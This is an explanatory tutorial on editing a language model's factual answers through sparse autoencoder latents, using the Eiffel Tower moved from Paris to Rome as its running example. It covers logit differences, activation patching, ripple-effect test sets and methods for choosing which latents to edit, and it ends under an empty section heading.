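# Changing one of a language model's answers by editing autoencoder latents, and measuring the effect with logit differences

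## Facts, activations, logits and autoencoders

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives every possible next word a score. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a competent model gives "Paris" the highest score. To change the answer, researchers can take the numbers that the model has computed at some intermediate point, use a second network called an autoencoder to rewrite them as a set of separate values, change a few of those values, and let the model finish from the altered numbers. If the edit works, the model answers "Rome". The edit doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers fixed during training), so the model answers "Paris" again the next time it runs without the edit.

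The technique comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to work out what trained networks compute and how. A "fact" here is only a regularity in a model's answers. For example, a model has the fact about the Eiffel Tower if it ranks Paris first when the prompt asks which city the tower is in. Most of the difficulty is in testing whether something inside the network corresponds to that one fact and could be changed without disturbing anything else.

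### From a prompt to scores

Most current language models are transformers, which work on tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The number of tokens in a name matters to an experimenter because a name that takes several has no single score. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested edits to what an early OpenAI model had learned about cities and dropped every city whose name took more than one token. The Eiffel Tower example treats Paris and Rome as one token each.

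The model starts by looking up a vector, that is, a list of numbers, for each token. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives typical sizes for a small model: about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary and about 768 numbers in each vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. An attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward part works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it, as the formula in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) makes plain:

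vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

This running vector is called the residual stream, and there is one for each token position. The name and this way of thinking about it owe much to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the residual stream as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Later layers receive the results of earlier layers only through the residual stream. So if someone alters the vector after layer 10, layer 11 and everything after it use the altered version.

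An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. If each of the eight words in the Eiffel Tower prompt were one token, that model would produce 256 residual-stream vectors, or a little over a million numbers. An editor must choose which vectors to change, and both the token and the layer matter. Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so the activations at "Tower" can't depend on the later words "city of". Only the last position has access to the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from there. Chaudhary and Geiger edited the activation at the city's own token, and even their most effective method got worse after layer 7. They attribute this to the model having moved its information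 about the city to other positions by then.

At the top of the stack the model rescales the last position's vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. The result is one number for each token in the vocabulary, its logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(logit of i) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

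The outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 (*Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures*, 2024). The running example has only four possible next tokens, with "other" standing in for the rest of the vocabulary, and all its numbers are invented.

| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 6 | 403.4 | 0.973 |
| Rome | 2 | 7.4 | 0.018 |
| London | 1 | 2.7 | 0.007 |
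| other | 0 | 1.0 | 0.002 |

The logit difference is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, here 6 − 2 = 4. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a difference of 4 makes Paris exp(4), or about 55, times as probable as Rome. To put Rome ahead of Paris, an edit has to bring the difference below zero. The logit of 6 has no meaning by itself, because adding 10 to all four logits would leave every probability the same. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) make this point in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* and list the logit difference among the usual measures of an intervention's effect.

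### Standard and sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder turns the input into a code, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the input. In a standard autoencoder the code is usually smaller than the input, so the encoder cannot pass everything along. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (Michelucci, 2022) gives an example using images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. With a code of 8 numbers, the autoencoder reconstructs a 4 as a 9. With 16 numbers the reconstructed digits are mostly legible, and with 64 they are much better.

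Training adjusts both halves to make the average squared distance between input and output small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is the input, x̂ (read "x-hat") is the reconstruction, and x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. Codes of this kind are generally dense, meaning that most of their numbers are nonzero for most inputs. The loss does not favor codes whose individual numbers are meaningful on their own.

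A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, has a code much larger than its input. A network with so much room could copy the input across and learn nothing, a problem that *Representation Learning* (2012) describes for oversized codes in general. To prevent this, an SAE lets only a few entries of the code differ from zero at a time. Each entry is called a latent (many papers say "feature"). In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on the residual stream of GPT-4.

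In the general form that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give, with simpler letters, an SAE is two lines:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The input x is an activation from the language model. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix E, adds a constant vector b and applies a function σ, which sets most of the results to zero. That gives the list of latent values z. The decoder multiplies z by a second matrix D and adds another constant vector c. Written out, the second line reads

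x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where each d is a column of D. These columns are the decoder directions. If latent 12 has the value 3, the decoder adds three times d₁₂ to the reconstruction; raise the latent to 4 and the reconstruction moves by exactly one more d₁₂. This is what makes the latents convenient handles for an edit. The effect on the activation is known in advance. What the later layers will make of the new activation is not, since they are far from linear.

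SAEs differ mostly in σ. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Top-k keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If the inputs to σ are 2.0, 0.7, 0.3 and −0.5 (again invented), ReLU leaves the first three active, top-k with k = 1 leaves only 2.0, and JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 leaves 2.0 and 0.7.

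The training loss has a second term to reward sparsity:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

S(z) grows as the code gets less sparse, and λ sets its weight relative to reconstruction accuracy. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used ReLU and took S to be the sum of the absolute latent values, the L1 penalty. This penalty falls when a latent's value falls, even if the latent stays active, so training pushes values below what an accurate reconstruction needs. This shrinkage is a problem for editing because a latent value that is too low understates how much of its direction the activation contains. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid it by counting the nonzero latents instead (the L0 penalty), which requires an approximation during training because a count gives no usable gradient. Gao and colleagues need no sparsity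 penalty, since top-k fixes the number of active latents directly.

All of these designs trade accuracy against sparsity. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that, for a given size and training method, fewer active latents typically mean a worse reconstruction. Reconstruction errors can change the language model's behaviour even when no latent has been edited. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's own activation with the output of their largest autoencoder, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. Chaudhary and Geiger made the same substitution at layer 1 of GPT-2 small and checked how much of the model's city knowledge survived. OpenAI's SAE preserved 95% of it, another public SAE about half, and a third SAE almost none. If "Paris" disappears when an experimenter swaps in the reconstruction, the cause may simply be a poor autoencoder, which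 is one reason some editing procedures add the reconstruction error back.

### Why sparsity might help

Researchers edit autoencoder latents instead of the model's own individual numbers because those numbers rarely stand for one thing. A neuron in a transformer is a single value inside the feed-forward part of a layer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that might respond to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. Turning down such a neuron, called polysemantic, to get rid of Paris may also change how the model handles dates. The coordinates of the residual stream are no better to edit. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that connect to it, without changing the model's behaviour. There is therefore little reason for the 300th number in the vector to mean anything in particular.

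A popular explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies in small artificial networks. A space of 768 dimensions has room for at most 768 directions at right angles to each other. If a network represents more things than that, some of the directions must overlap, and reading one also picks up a little of the others. This interference does little harm when each thing is rare, because two overlapping directions are then seldom used on the same input. Room in a transformer's residual stream is limited. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below have about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

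If that picture is right, an activation is a sum of a few directions from a very large set. An SAE's decoder builds its output the same way, and researchers hope that training will recover the network's own directions, one per latent. There might then be a latent for being in Paris and another for being in Rome. Turning the first down and the second up would make the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, without changing its answers about the tower's height or designer.

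This is a hypothesis, and there are decent reasons to doubt it. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes superposition as likely to generalise to real networks, but is much less certain about the geometry it found. Superposition is also not the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. As Ferrando and colleagues explain, a network could keep its directions at right angles to each other without aligning them with individual neurons, and then a rotation would be enough to recover them, without a larger code. The most basic reason for doubt is that the autoencoder's training loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, and contains no term for meaning, facts, or what the language model does next.

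Early results are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe latents, then tested how well the descriptions predicted when each latent would be active. The predictions were better for their latents than for neurons and several other decompositions, though the advantage had nearly disappeared by the last layer. They also found separate latents for apostrophes in different contexts, such as "don't" and "we'll". If Paris is also split across several latents, editing one will leave the others unchanged. Chaudhary and Geiger tested directly whether editing latents could change a city's country without changing its continent, and vice versa. Three of the four SAEs did worse than plain neurons, and the fourth roughly matched them.

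### Reading an activation and editing it

Cunningham and colleagues' descriptions and Chaudhary and Geiger's edits are evidence about different things. The descriptions are evidence about whether one can tell from an activation what the text is about. The standard tool for reading activations in this way is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from the activation. A probe might learn to tell landmarks in Paris from landmarks in Rome with near-perfect accuracy. Ferrando and colleagues stress that this shows only a correlation, since the information could be in the activation without affecting the answer.

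The same objection applies to latents. A latent that is active at every mention of Paris may describe the activation well without corresponding to a direction the network uses. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point in their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They cite a finding that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A high score can therefore be weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions the network uses.

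Editing a latent is a more demanding test than observing when it is active. The experimenter changes the latent's value, runs the rest of the model, and checks whether the output changes as expected. One of the apostrophe latents found by Cunningham and colleagues passed both tests. It was active mostly on apostrophes, and when they removed its contribution from the residual stream, the logit for "s", which often follows an apostrophe, fell the most. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use similar edits to check the labels that people attach to latents. If a label is right, turning the latent up should bring the labelled topic into the model's text. They also distinguish the encoder's role, detection, from the decoder's, generation. The pattern that best detects a property may include things unrelated to it, which is a reason to treat the decoder direction as the better guide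 to what a latent represents.

A successful edit shows that the altered numbers influence the answer, which a probe cannot show, but it does not show that the latent represents only Paris. The edit may also have pushed the activation into a region that no ordinary text would produce. Ferrando and colleagues raise this worry about interventions that replace activations with zeros or add noise to them, since a model's behaviour in such regions may reveal little about how it works on real prompts.

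## Defining the edit and its test questions

An edited model might place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and also answer that people near it speak Italian. Whether the second answer is a success or a fault depends on what the experimenter wanted to change, and someone who decides this after seeing the results can make almost any edit look good. It is better to decide beforehand which prompt to edit, which answer to replace and with what, where the new latent values come from, and which other answers should change.

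### The prompts and the answers

The experimenter edits the model's run on the base prompt, here "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The original answer is Paris and the new answer is Rome. The replacement values come from a source prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of". In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on the source prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the base prompt and overwrites one or more activations with the saved ones. An interchange intervention on latents works the same way but copies only the values of chosen latents.

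The source prompt limits what a patch can change, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Patching between sentences about the Colosseum and the Louvre shows where the model handles the landmark. If the second sentence is an Italian version of the first, the patch shows where the model represents the language of the prompt. The two prompts in the running example differ only in the landmark, as they should for this edit. But the Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower differ in age, material and shape as well as city, and copying a whole activation copies all of these differences. It helps to add source prompts about other things in Rome, such as the Trevi Fountain, and look for what all the source prompts share.

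The token positions in the two prompts also have to correspond. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, used 145 pairs of prompts with equal numbers of tokens and different answers. "Eiffel Tower" and "Colosseum" may well have different numbers of tokens. If they do, the experimenter can match the last tokens of the two names.

Before the edit, the model has to answer correctly about both facts. If it doesn't place the Colosseum in Rome, the source run has no representation of that answer to copy. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) counted a fact as known if GPT-2 XL, always continuing with its top-ranked token, named the right answer before any other capitalised word. The correct token's average probability on these prompts was only 27.0%, so a model can pass this test and still give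 most of its probability to other continuations. The test questions need the same check. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) kept only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit. For GPT-2, that left 71% of the questions about popular subjects and 29% of those about recently added facts.

One-token answers are the easiest to compare. For longer answers, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*) look only at the first token, for example "Wash" for Washington. This is quick, but other words can begin with the same token. Cohen and colleagues let the model write up to 20 tokens and accept the answer if one of its names appears anywhere in the text. This handles long names, but it gives a yes or no instead of a logit difference,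 and it would accept "not in Rome" when the answer is Rome. A third option is to compute the probability of the whole name by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below 1, so it is safer to compare each name's probability before and after the edit than to compare a long name with a short one.

If two answers share a first token, their first-token logit difference is zero whatever the edit does. For example, New York and New Orleans may both start with the token "New". The experimenter can then put "New" at the end of the prompt and compare "York" with "Orleans", or pick another pair.

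### Four groups of test questions

| Group | Example | Answer before | Wanted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | "To see the Eiffel Tower, visit the city of" | Paris | Rome |
| Consequences | "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" | France | Italy |
| Other facts about the subject | "The Eiffel Tower is made of" | iron | iron |
| Facts about other subjects | "The Louvre is in the city of" | Paris | Paris |

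The questions about iron and the Louvre are control questions, and a changed answer to either is leakage.

Test sets of this kind are heavily influenced by CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built to evaluate ROME, their method for changing a fact by altering the weights of one feed-forward layer. CounterFact has 21,919 records. A record typically contains a true fact with a false replacement, two paraphrases of the prompt, and ten "neighbourhood" prompts about other subjects for which the original answer is correct. In Meng and colleagues' example, neighbours of the Eiffel Tower might include the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées. An edit passes on a paraphrase if the new answer is now more probable than the old one, and on a neighbour if the old answer is still more probable.

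The paraphrases show whether an edit works only for one wording. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL under a tight limit on how far each weight could move, the new answer was more likely than the original on 99.1% of the edited prompts but on only 48.7% of the paraphrases. The neighbours show whether the edit also changes answers about other subjects. Meng and colleagues chose closely related subjects because the model represents them similarly, which makes accidental changes more likely. An older test, zsRE, uses an unrelated fact as its control, and GPT-2 XL's score on that control was 24.2% before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% after each of seven editing methods. On CounterFact's neighbours, fine-tuning without the limit cut the score from 78.1% to 40.4%. The unedited model also got some neighbours wrong, which is a reason to run every control question without the edit first.

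CounterFact's neighbours all share the original answer, so testing only on them can leave some side effects undetected. An edit that suppresses "Paris" everywhere will fail on the Louvre, but one that mildly favours "Rome" everywhere may show up only on a subject from a third city, such as Big Ben. It makes sense to include both kinds of subject.

Unlike a weight edit, a latent edit lasts for only one run, so the experimenter has to repeat it for each test question, at a position defined by a rule such as "the last token of the subject". For a question about the Louvre, the edit must act at the last token of "Louvre". If it acts only at the word "Tower", it can't affect a sentence without that word, so a perfect score on the Louvre wouldn't show that the edit leaves other facts unchanged.

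### When one changed fact implies another

CounterFact doesn't systematically test the tower's country or material. Cohen and colleagues wrote the RippleEdits benchmark to fill this kind of gap. They report 5,000 edits in their abstract, though the three subsets they describe add up to 4,000. They call the further changes that an edit implies its ripple effects. For each of 54 relations, such as "mother" or "capital", they listed by hand the other relations that depend on it. If a person's mother changes, that person's siblings and aunts may change too. Hand-written rules give the new answers, and the answers for relations not on the list should stay the same.

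Five of the six criteria apply to an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The model should draw logical consequences, such as that the tower is in Italy. It should combine the new fact with other facts about Rome, so that it names Rome's mayor when asked for the mayor of the tower's city. It should also use the new fact when a question starts from another subject, such as where Gustave Eiffel's most famous tower stands. Questions that use another name for the tower, such as "La Tour Eiffel", should get the new location too, and unrelated facts about the tower should stay the same. The sixth criterion covers relations with several answers, where adding one sibling for a person should not remove the others.

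Weight edits did badly on these tests, with average accuracy between 38% and 66%, even though Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had succeeded on the edited fact. Accuracy was at least 86.8% in every setting on questions that used an alternative name for the subject. Questions about logical consequences were much harder, especially for well-known subjects. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% on these questions for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for popular ones, which would surely include facts about the Eiffel Tower. GPT-2 retained only 34% to 39% of the other facts about the edited subject, depending on the editing method.

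It is hard to decide whether the local language should change with the edit. Cohen and colleagues give a similar example when they say that if Rome were in France, the language spoken there would have to change. By that rule, an edited model that answers "Italian" when asked about the language spoken around the Eiffel Tower is being consistent. Chaudhary and Geiger followed the opposite rule in their test with countries and continents. As in RAVEL, the benchmark the test came from, a continent that changed along with the country counted as a failure. Their rule suits an experimenter asking whether latents separate one attribute from another, while Cohen and colleagues' rule suits one who wants the edited model's answers to fit together. The experimenter should pick a rule before starting, and can still report the language questions separately.

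If the edit also changes the model's answer about the local language, two extra runs can help explain why. The first weakens the edit until the model answers Paris again. If the model still gives Italian as the local language, the edit is probably acting on language directly and not through the city. The second run leaves the activations alone and begins the prompt with "Imagine that the Eiffel Tower were in Rome". The answer is a rough guide to what the model infers from the move. Cohen and colleagues tested such prompts as a baseline, and on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model the prompts beat the editing method ROME by 29 points on average. The guide is still rough because GPT-3 with such prompts got only 33.3% of the logical consequences of recent facts right.

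Some questions will stay ambiguous, such as those about the tower's history, because the edit doesn't specify whether the tower was always in Rome or moved there last year. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a clear way to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

Later papers look for the causes of ripple effects, but they don't always use the term in the same way. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) compares GradSim, a measure of how similar the gradients for two facts are, with how well edits carry over to related facts. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses "ripple effect" mainly for an unwanted side effect, and proposes that it comes from correlation between facts in the model's internal space. The ripples that Cohen and colleagues describe are desirable, so a ripple score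 means little unless the term is defined. Research on the subject continues, for example in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

### Choosing a layer and a token position

The experimenter also has to choose where to make the edit, usually by running a sweep. They copy the residual-stream vector from the source run into the base run at one layer and position, record how far the logit difference moves towards Rome, and repeat this with a separate run for each combination of layer and position. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large pieces, such as whole residual-stream vectors, and moving to smaller ones later. Autoencoder latents are among the smallest pieces.

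Some strong results in a sweep are trivial. Copying the final position's vector after the last layer copies the finished answer, and copying all of the subject's token vectors before the first layer has the same effect as changing the prompt. The useful locations are in between, and they depend on how information about the subject moves through the model.

Geva and colleagues traced this movement in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J by blocking the final position's attention to chosen words over several layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Doing the same for the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers were earlier. They also converted the vector at the subject's last token into a ranking of words. In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 words were associated with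 the subject. On their account, the model gathers facts about the subject at its last token, and the final position then extracts the one needed to complete the prompt.

A patch at "Tower" should therefore work in early and middle layers and lose its effect once the information has moved to the final position. In later layers, the patch has to go to the final position. The choice of position also affects the likely results on the test questions. The vector at "Tower" feeds answers about city, country and material, so an edit there could carry over to the answer about the country, but it could also damage the answer about the material. An edit at the final position, late in the network, may do little more than raise the logit of "Rome".

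The rule about last tokens has exceptions. In Meng and colleagues' examples, the decisive word was "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric" and "Windows" in "Windows Media Player". Similarly, "Eiffel" could matter more than "Tower". The components that matter also differ between models, so a sweep of one model is a poor substitute for a sweep of another. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that early feed-forward layers are important for recall in GPT-type models, but that attention matters more in Qwen models, a family from Alibaba.

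### Adding noise or swapping the subject

Meng and colleagues found their locations with a different sweep, causal tracing. They added random noise to the subject's token vectors, which cut the correct answer's average probability in GPT-2 XL from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored one original activation at a time and measured how much of the probability returned. Restoring middle layers at the subject's last token or the last layers at the prompt's final token had a large effect. When they restored only feed-forward outputs, several layers at a time, the effect was concentrated at the subject's last token. This result did much to establish the idea that middle feed-forward layers store facts.

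Zhang and Nanda tested how much the result depends on the noise. They restored feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL, once after adding noise and once after swapping the subject for another, as with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a much weaker one with swapping. Across the different numbers of adjacent layers they restored together, the peaks with noise were 2 to 5 times as high. This held whether they measured probability or logit difference.

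Their explanation is that noise puts the model into states it never met in training. The evidence, which they call tentative, comes from another task, where GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) copy the right name, and on normal prompts they give it 0.58 of their attention on average. Under noise, they give 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the wrong one. Restoring the heads that guide these name-copying heads repaired the model's answer fully after a swap, but only about halfway after noise.

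Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping whenever a suitable pair of prompts exists. They don't say that the noise results are illusory, and in arithmetic problems on GPT-J, swapping sometimes gave the sharper peaks. There is a simpler reason to use swapping for the Rome edit. The edit has to introduce Rome as the answer, and a noisy prompt can show where Paris gets lost but has no new answer to copy.

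### Whether locating a fact shows where to edit it

The layer where the sweep locates a fact may not be the best layer to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact and several layers, they compared the strength of the causal-tracing effect with how well ROME inserted a false answer at that layer. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and about zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%.

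Part of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to store it, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They think tracing shows where the model carries information, which may not be where an edit works best.

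The finding may apply less strongly to latent edits. ROME searches for whatever vector will produce the new answer, which helps explain why it works nearly everywhere. An interchange intervention can only use values from the source run. If copying the entire vector from the Colosseum prompt doesn't change the answer from Paris, copying a few of its latents is unlikely to do better, so a sweep with swapped subjects can at least rule out locations. Hase and colleagues relied mainly on noise, and Zhang and Nanda's results give some reason to expect that swapping subjects would produce a different map. Neither group tested whether such a map predicts how well latent edits work. An experimenter should therefore try the actual edit at several promising layers and choose among them using prompts outside the test set.

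## Choosing which latents to edit

After choosing a layer and a token position, the experimenter needs to find the latents that represent the Colosseum's city and leave out those that represent its other properties. If an SAE keeps 32 latents active per token, at most 64 can have different values in the two runs, however large the autoencoder is. Only these are candidates, because copying any other latent changes nothing.

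Experimenters choose among the candidate latents by checking when each one is active, which tokens its decoder direction promotes, or its attribution. They can also train a mask to select latents. These methods differ in how much work they require and in what they measure.

### Selecting by activation

The experimenter collects sentences about landmarks in Paris and sentences about other things, runs the model on both sets, encodes the activations, and ranks the latents by how differently they behave. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses a simple score:

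score = share of concept prompts on which the latent is active − share of neutral prompts on which it is active

A latent that is active on 90% of the Paris sentences and 5% of the others scores 0.85. Other rankings use the correlation between a latent's value and the model's output, or the difference between a latent's average values on the two sets. Scoring every latent takes one forward pass per prompt and requires no data beyond the sorted prompts. For the Rome edit, the experimenter would score the latents once for Paris, to find latents to turn down, and once for Rome, to find latents to turn up.

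Ablating (setting to zero) latents chosen this way can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, selected latents that were active on at least 90% of a task's prompts in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. In a task with arbitrary labels for groups of words, ablating the nine selected latents of a top-k SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The effect was much smaller with a ReLU SAE on a copying task, where ablating the five selected latents left accuracy at 95.7% and ablating the comparison sets left it at 98.3%.

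The order of the ranking is less reliable. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the top latents by activation score alone was consistently suboptimal across several tasks and methods of steering. Steering means pushing a model's output towards a concept by changing its activations. A concept can be split across several latents, and those whose directions resemble a probe's tend to steer about equally well, so a cut-off by score can leave out useful ones. *Look Before You Steer* therefore also checks how each latent affects the output. It keeps the 300 latents with the highest scores, fixes each in turn at a set value, and drops any that changes the output probabilities by less than 0.01 in total.

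### Selecting by promoted tokens

Decoder directions have the same number of dimensions as the residual stream, so the experimenter can multiply one by the unembedding matrix as if it were the model's final vector. This method, called the logit lens, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. For a latent representing Rome, "Rome", "Roman" and "Italy" might score highest. The calculation is one matrix multiplication and uses no prompts. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compares four interpretability methods and notes that only the logit lens needed no training data.

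The weakness is that this calculation skips every layer between the edit and the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, add a test that includes those layers. They list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes most, turn the latent up strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience,", and look at the token from the list that now ranks highest:

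output score = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability, after the edit minus before

The value before the edit is close to zero on a neutral prompt, so one forward pass per latent is enough. Each latent also gets an input score, which is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on its list of 20.

Latents rarely have both a high input score and a high output score. One latent at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B was active on "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Turning it up moderately had no visible effect, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent at layer 22 had an output score of 0.81, and turning it up produced fluent sentences about hair.

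Arad and colleagues report that dropping latents with low output scores improves steering two- to threefold over scores published earlier for AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods. Their own run without the filter already did better than those published scores, so the filter itself accounts for a smaller but still useful gain. It raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

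High output scores occur mostly in the last third of the layers, so this method suits an edit at the final position. It is less useful at "Tower", where a latent may represent the city without promoting "Paris". Such a latent would probably score near zero on a prompt like "In my experience,", where the next word isn't expected to be a city.

### Selecting by attribution

Attribution uses the actual base prompt and the actual pair of answers. For each latent, the experimenter calculates

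attribution = (new value − old value) × (d · g)

Here d is the latent's decoder direction. The vector g is the gradient of the output, in this case the logit difference between Paris and Rome, with respect to the activation. Each entry of g gives the rate at which the logit difference rises as the corresponding entry of the activation increases slightly. The dot product d · g is therefore the slope of the logit difference along the decoder direction, and multiplying it by the change in the latent's value gives an estimate of the edit's effect. Three latents with invented names and numbers show how this works:

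| Latent | Value in base run | Value in source run | d · g | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | 0 | 0.6 | −2.4 |
| Rome | 0 | 3 | −0.7 | −2.1 |
| Iron tower | 5 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.2 |

The logit difference starts at 4. Copying the Paris and Rome latents should change it by −4.5, to −0.5, which would put Rome ahead. The iron-tower latent changes most in value but has almost no effect on the choice between the cities, so it is not worth editing. Sign conventions vary. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, subtracts the new value from the old one, so its scores have the opposite sign.

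One backward pass is enough to score every latent because g is the same for all of them. The pass starts at the logit difference and applies the chain rule back through the layers, which gives the gradient at every layer and position. Scoring each latent then requires only a dot product between g and that latent's decoder direction. *SAGE* (2024) reports that the full procedure takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass.

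For one pair of prompts and one position, the experimenter could skip the estimate, copy each of the 64 candidate latents in turn, and measure each effect exactly. Attribution saves computation in wider searches. Testing 64 latents at each of 8 positions in 26 layers on 100 prompt pairs would take about 1.3 million forward passes, while attribution would take 300 passes.

*Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) also scores the SAE's reconstruction errors, which is a useful check on an interchange intervention. The attributions of all the latents and of the change in reconstruction error add up to the attribution of copying the whole activation. If the error's share is large, the latents are missing part of what separates Paris from Rome, and no choice of latents will recover it.

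### Learning a mask

Differentiable binary masking trains the selection directly. Each latent gets a weight m between 0 and 1, and its edited value is a mixture:

edited value = (1 − m) × value in base run + m × value in source run

The experimenter decodes the mixed latents, runs the rest of the model, and adjusts the mixing weights by gradient descent so that the model gives the wanted answers on many prompt pairs. Training gradually pushes these weights towards 0 or 1, and the experimenter selects the latents whose weights end up near 1. The prompts can include control questions, whose answers should stay the same. In RAVEL, for example, copying latents from a prompt about Tokyo should make the model say that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer about the language spoken in Paris.

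Chaudhary and Geiger trained a mask to choose latents in their tests with countries and continents. This method takes the most computation of the four because it repeats forward and backward passes over a large set of pairs. The experimenter also has to know the right answer for each pair. If trained on only a few prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, the mask could fit those prompts and fail on others.

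The selections can also be very large. Hoang and colleagues applied the method to cities and their countries, using 5,000 base records and three SAEs with about 65,000 latents each. The method selected 12,900 latents in the ReLU SAE, 2,828 in the top-k SAE, and 3,654 in a variant of top-k. The same mask is used for many cities, so most of these latents are inactive on any one prompt. Depending on the SAE, 40% to 59% of the selected latents had a measurable effect on too few prompts to analyse. The fact that a latent is in the mask is therefore weak evidence that it matters for the Eiffel Tower.

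| Method | Computation | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | One forward pass per prompt for all latents | Prompts with and without the concept |
| Promoted tokens | One matrix multiplication, plus one forward pass per latent for the output score | None, or one neutral prompt |
| Attribution | Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair for all latents | Base and source prompts and the two answers |
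| Learned mask | Training over many prompt pairs | Prompt pairs with wanted answers, ideally including control questions |

### Why activation statistics cannot settle an edit's effect

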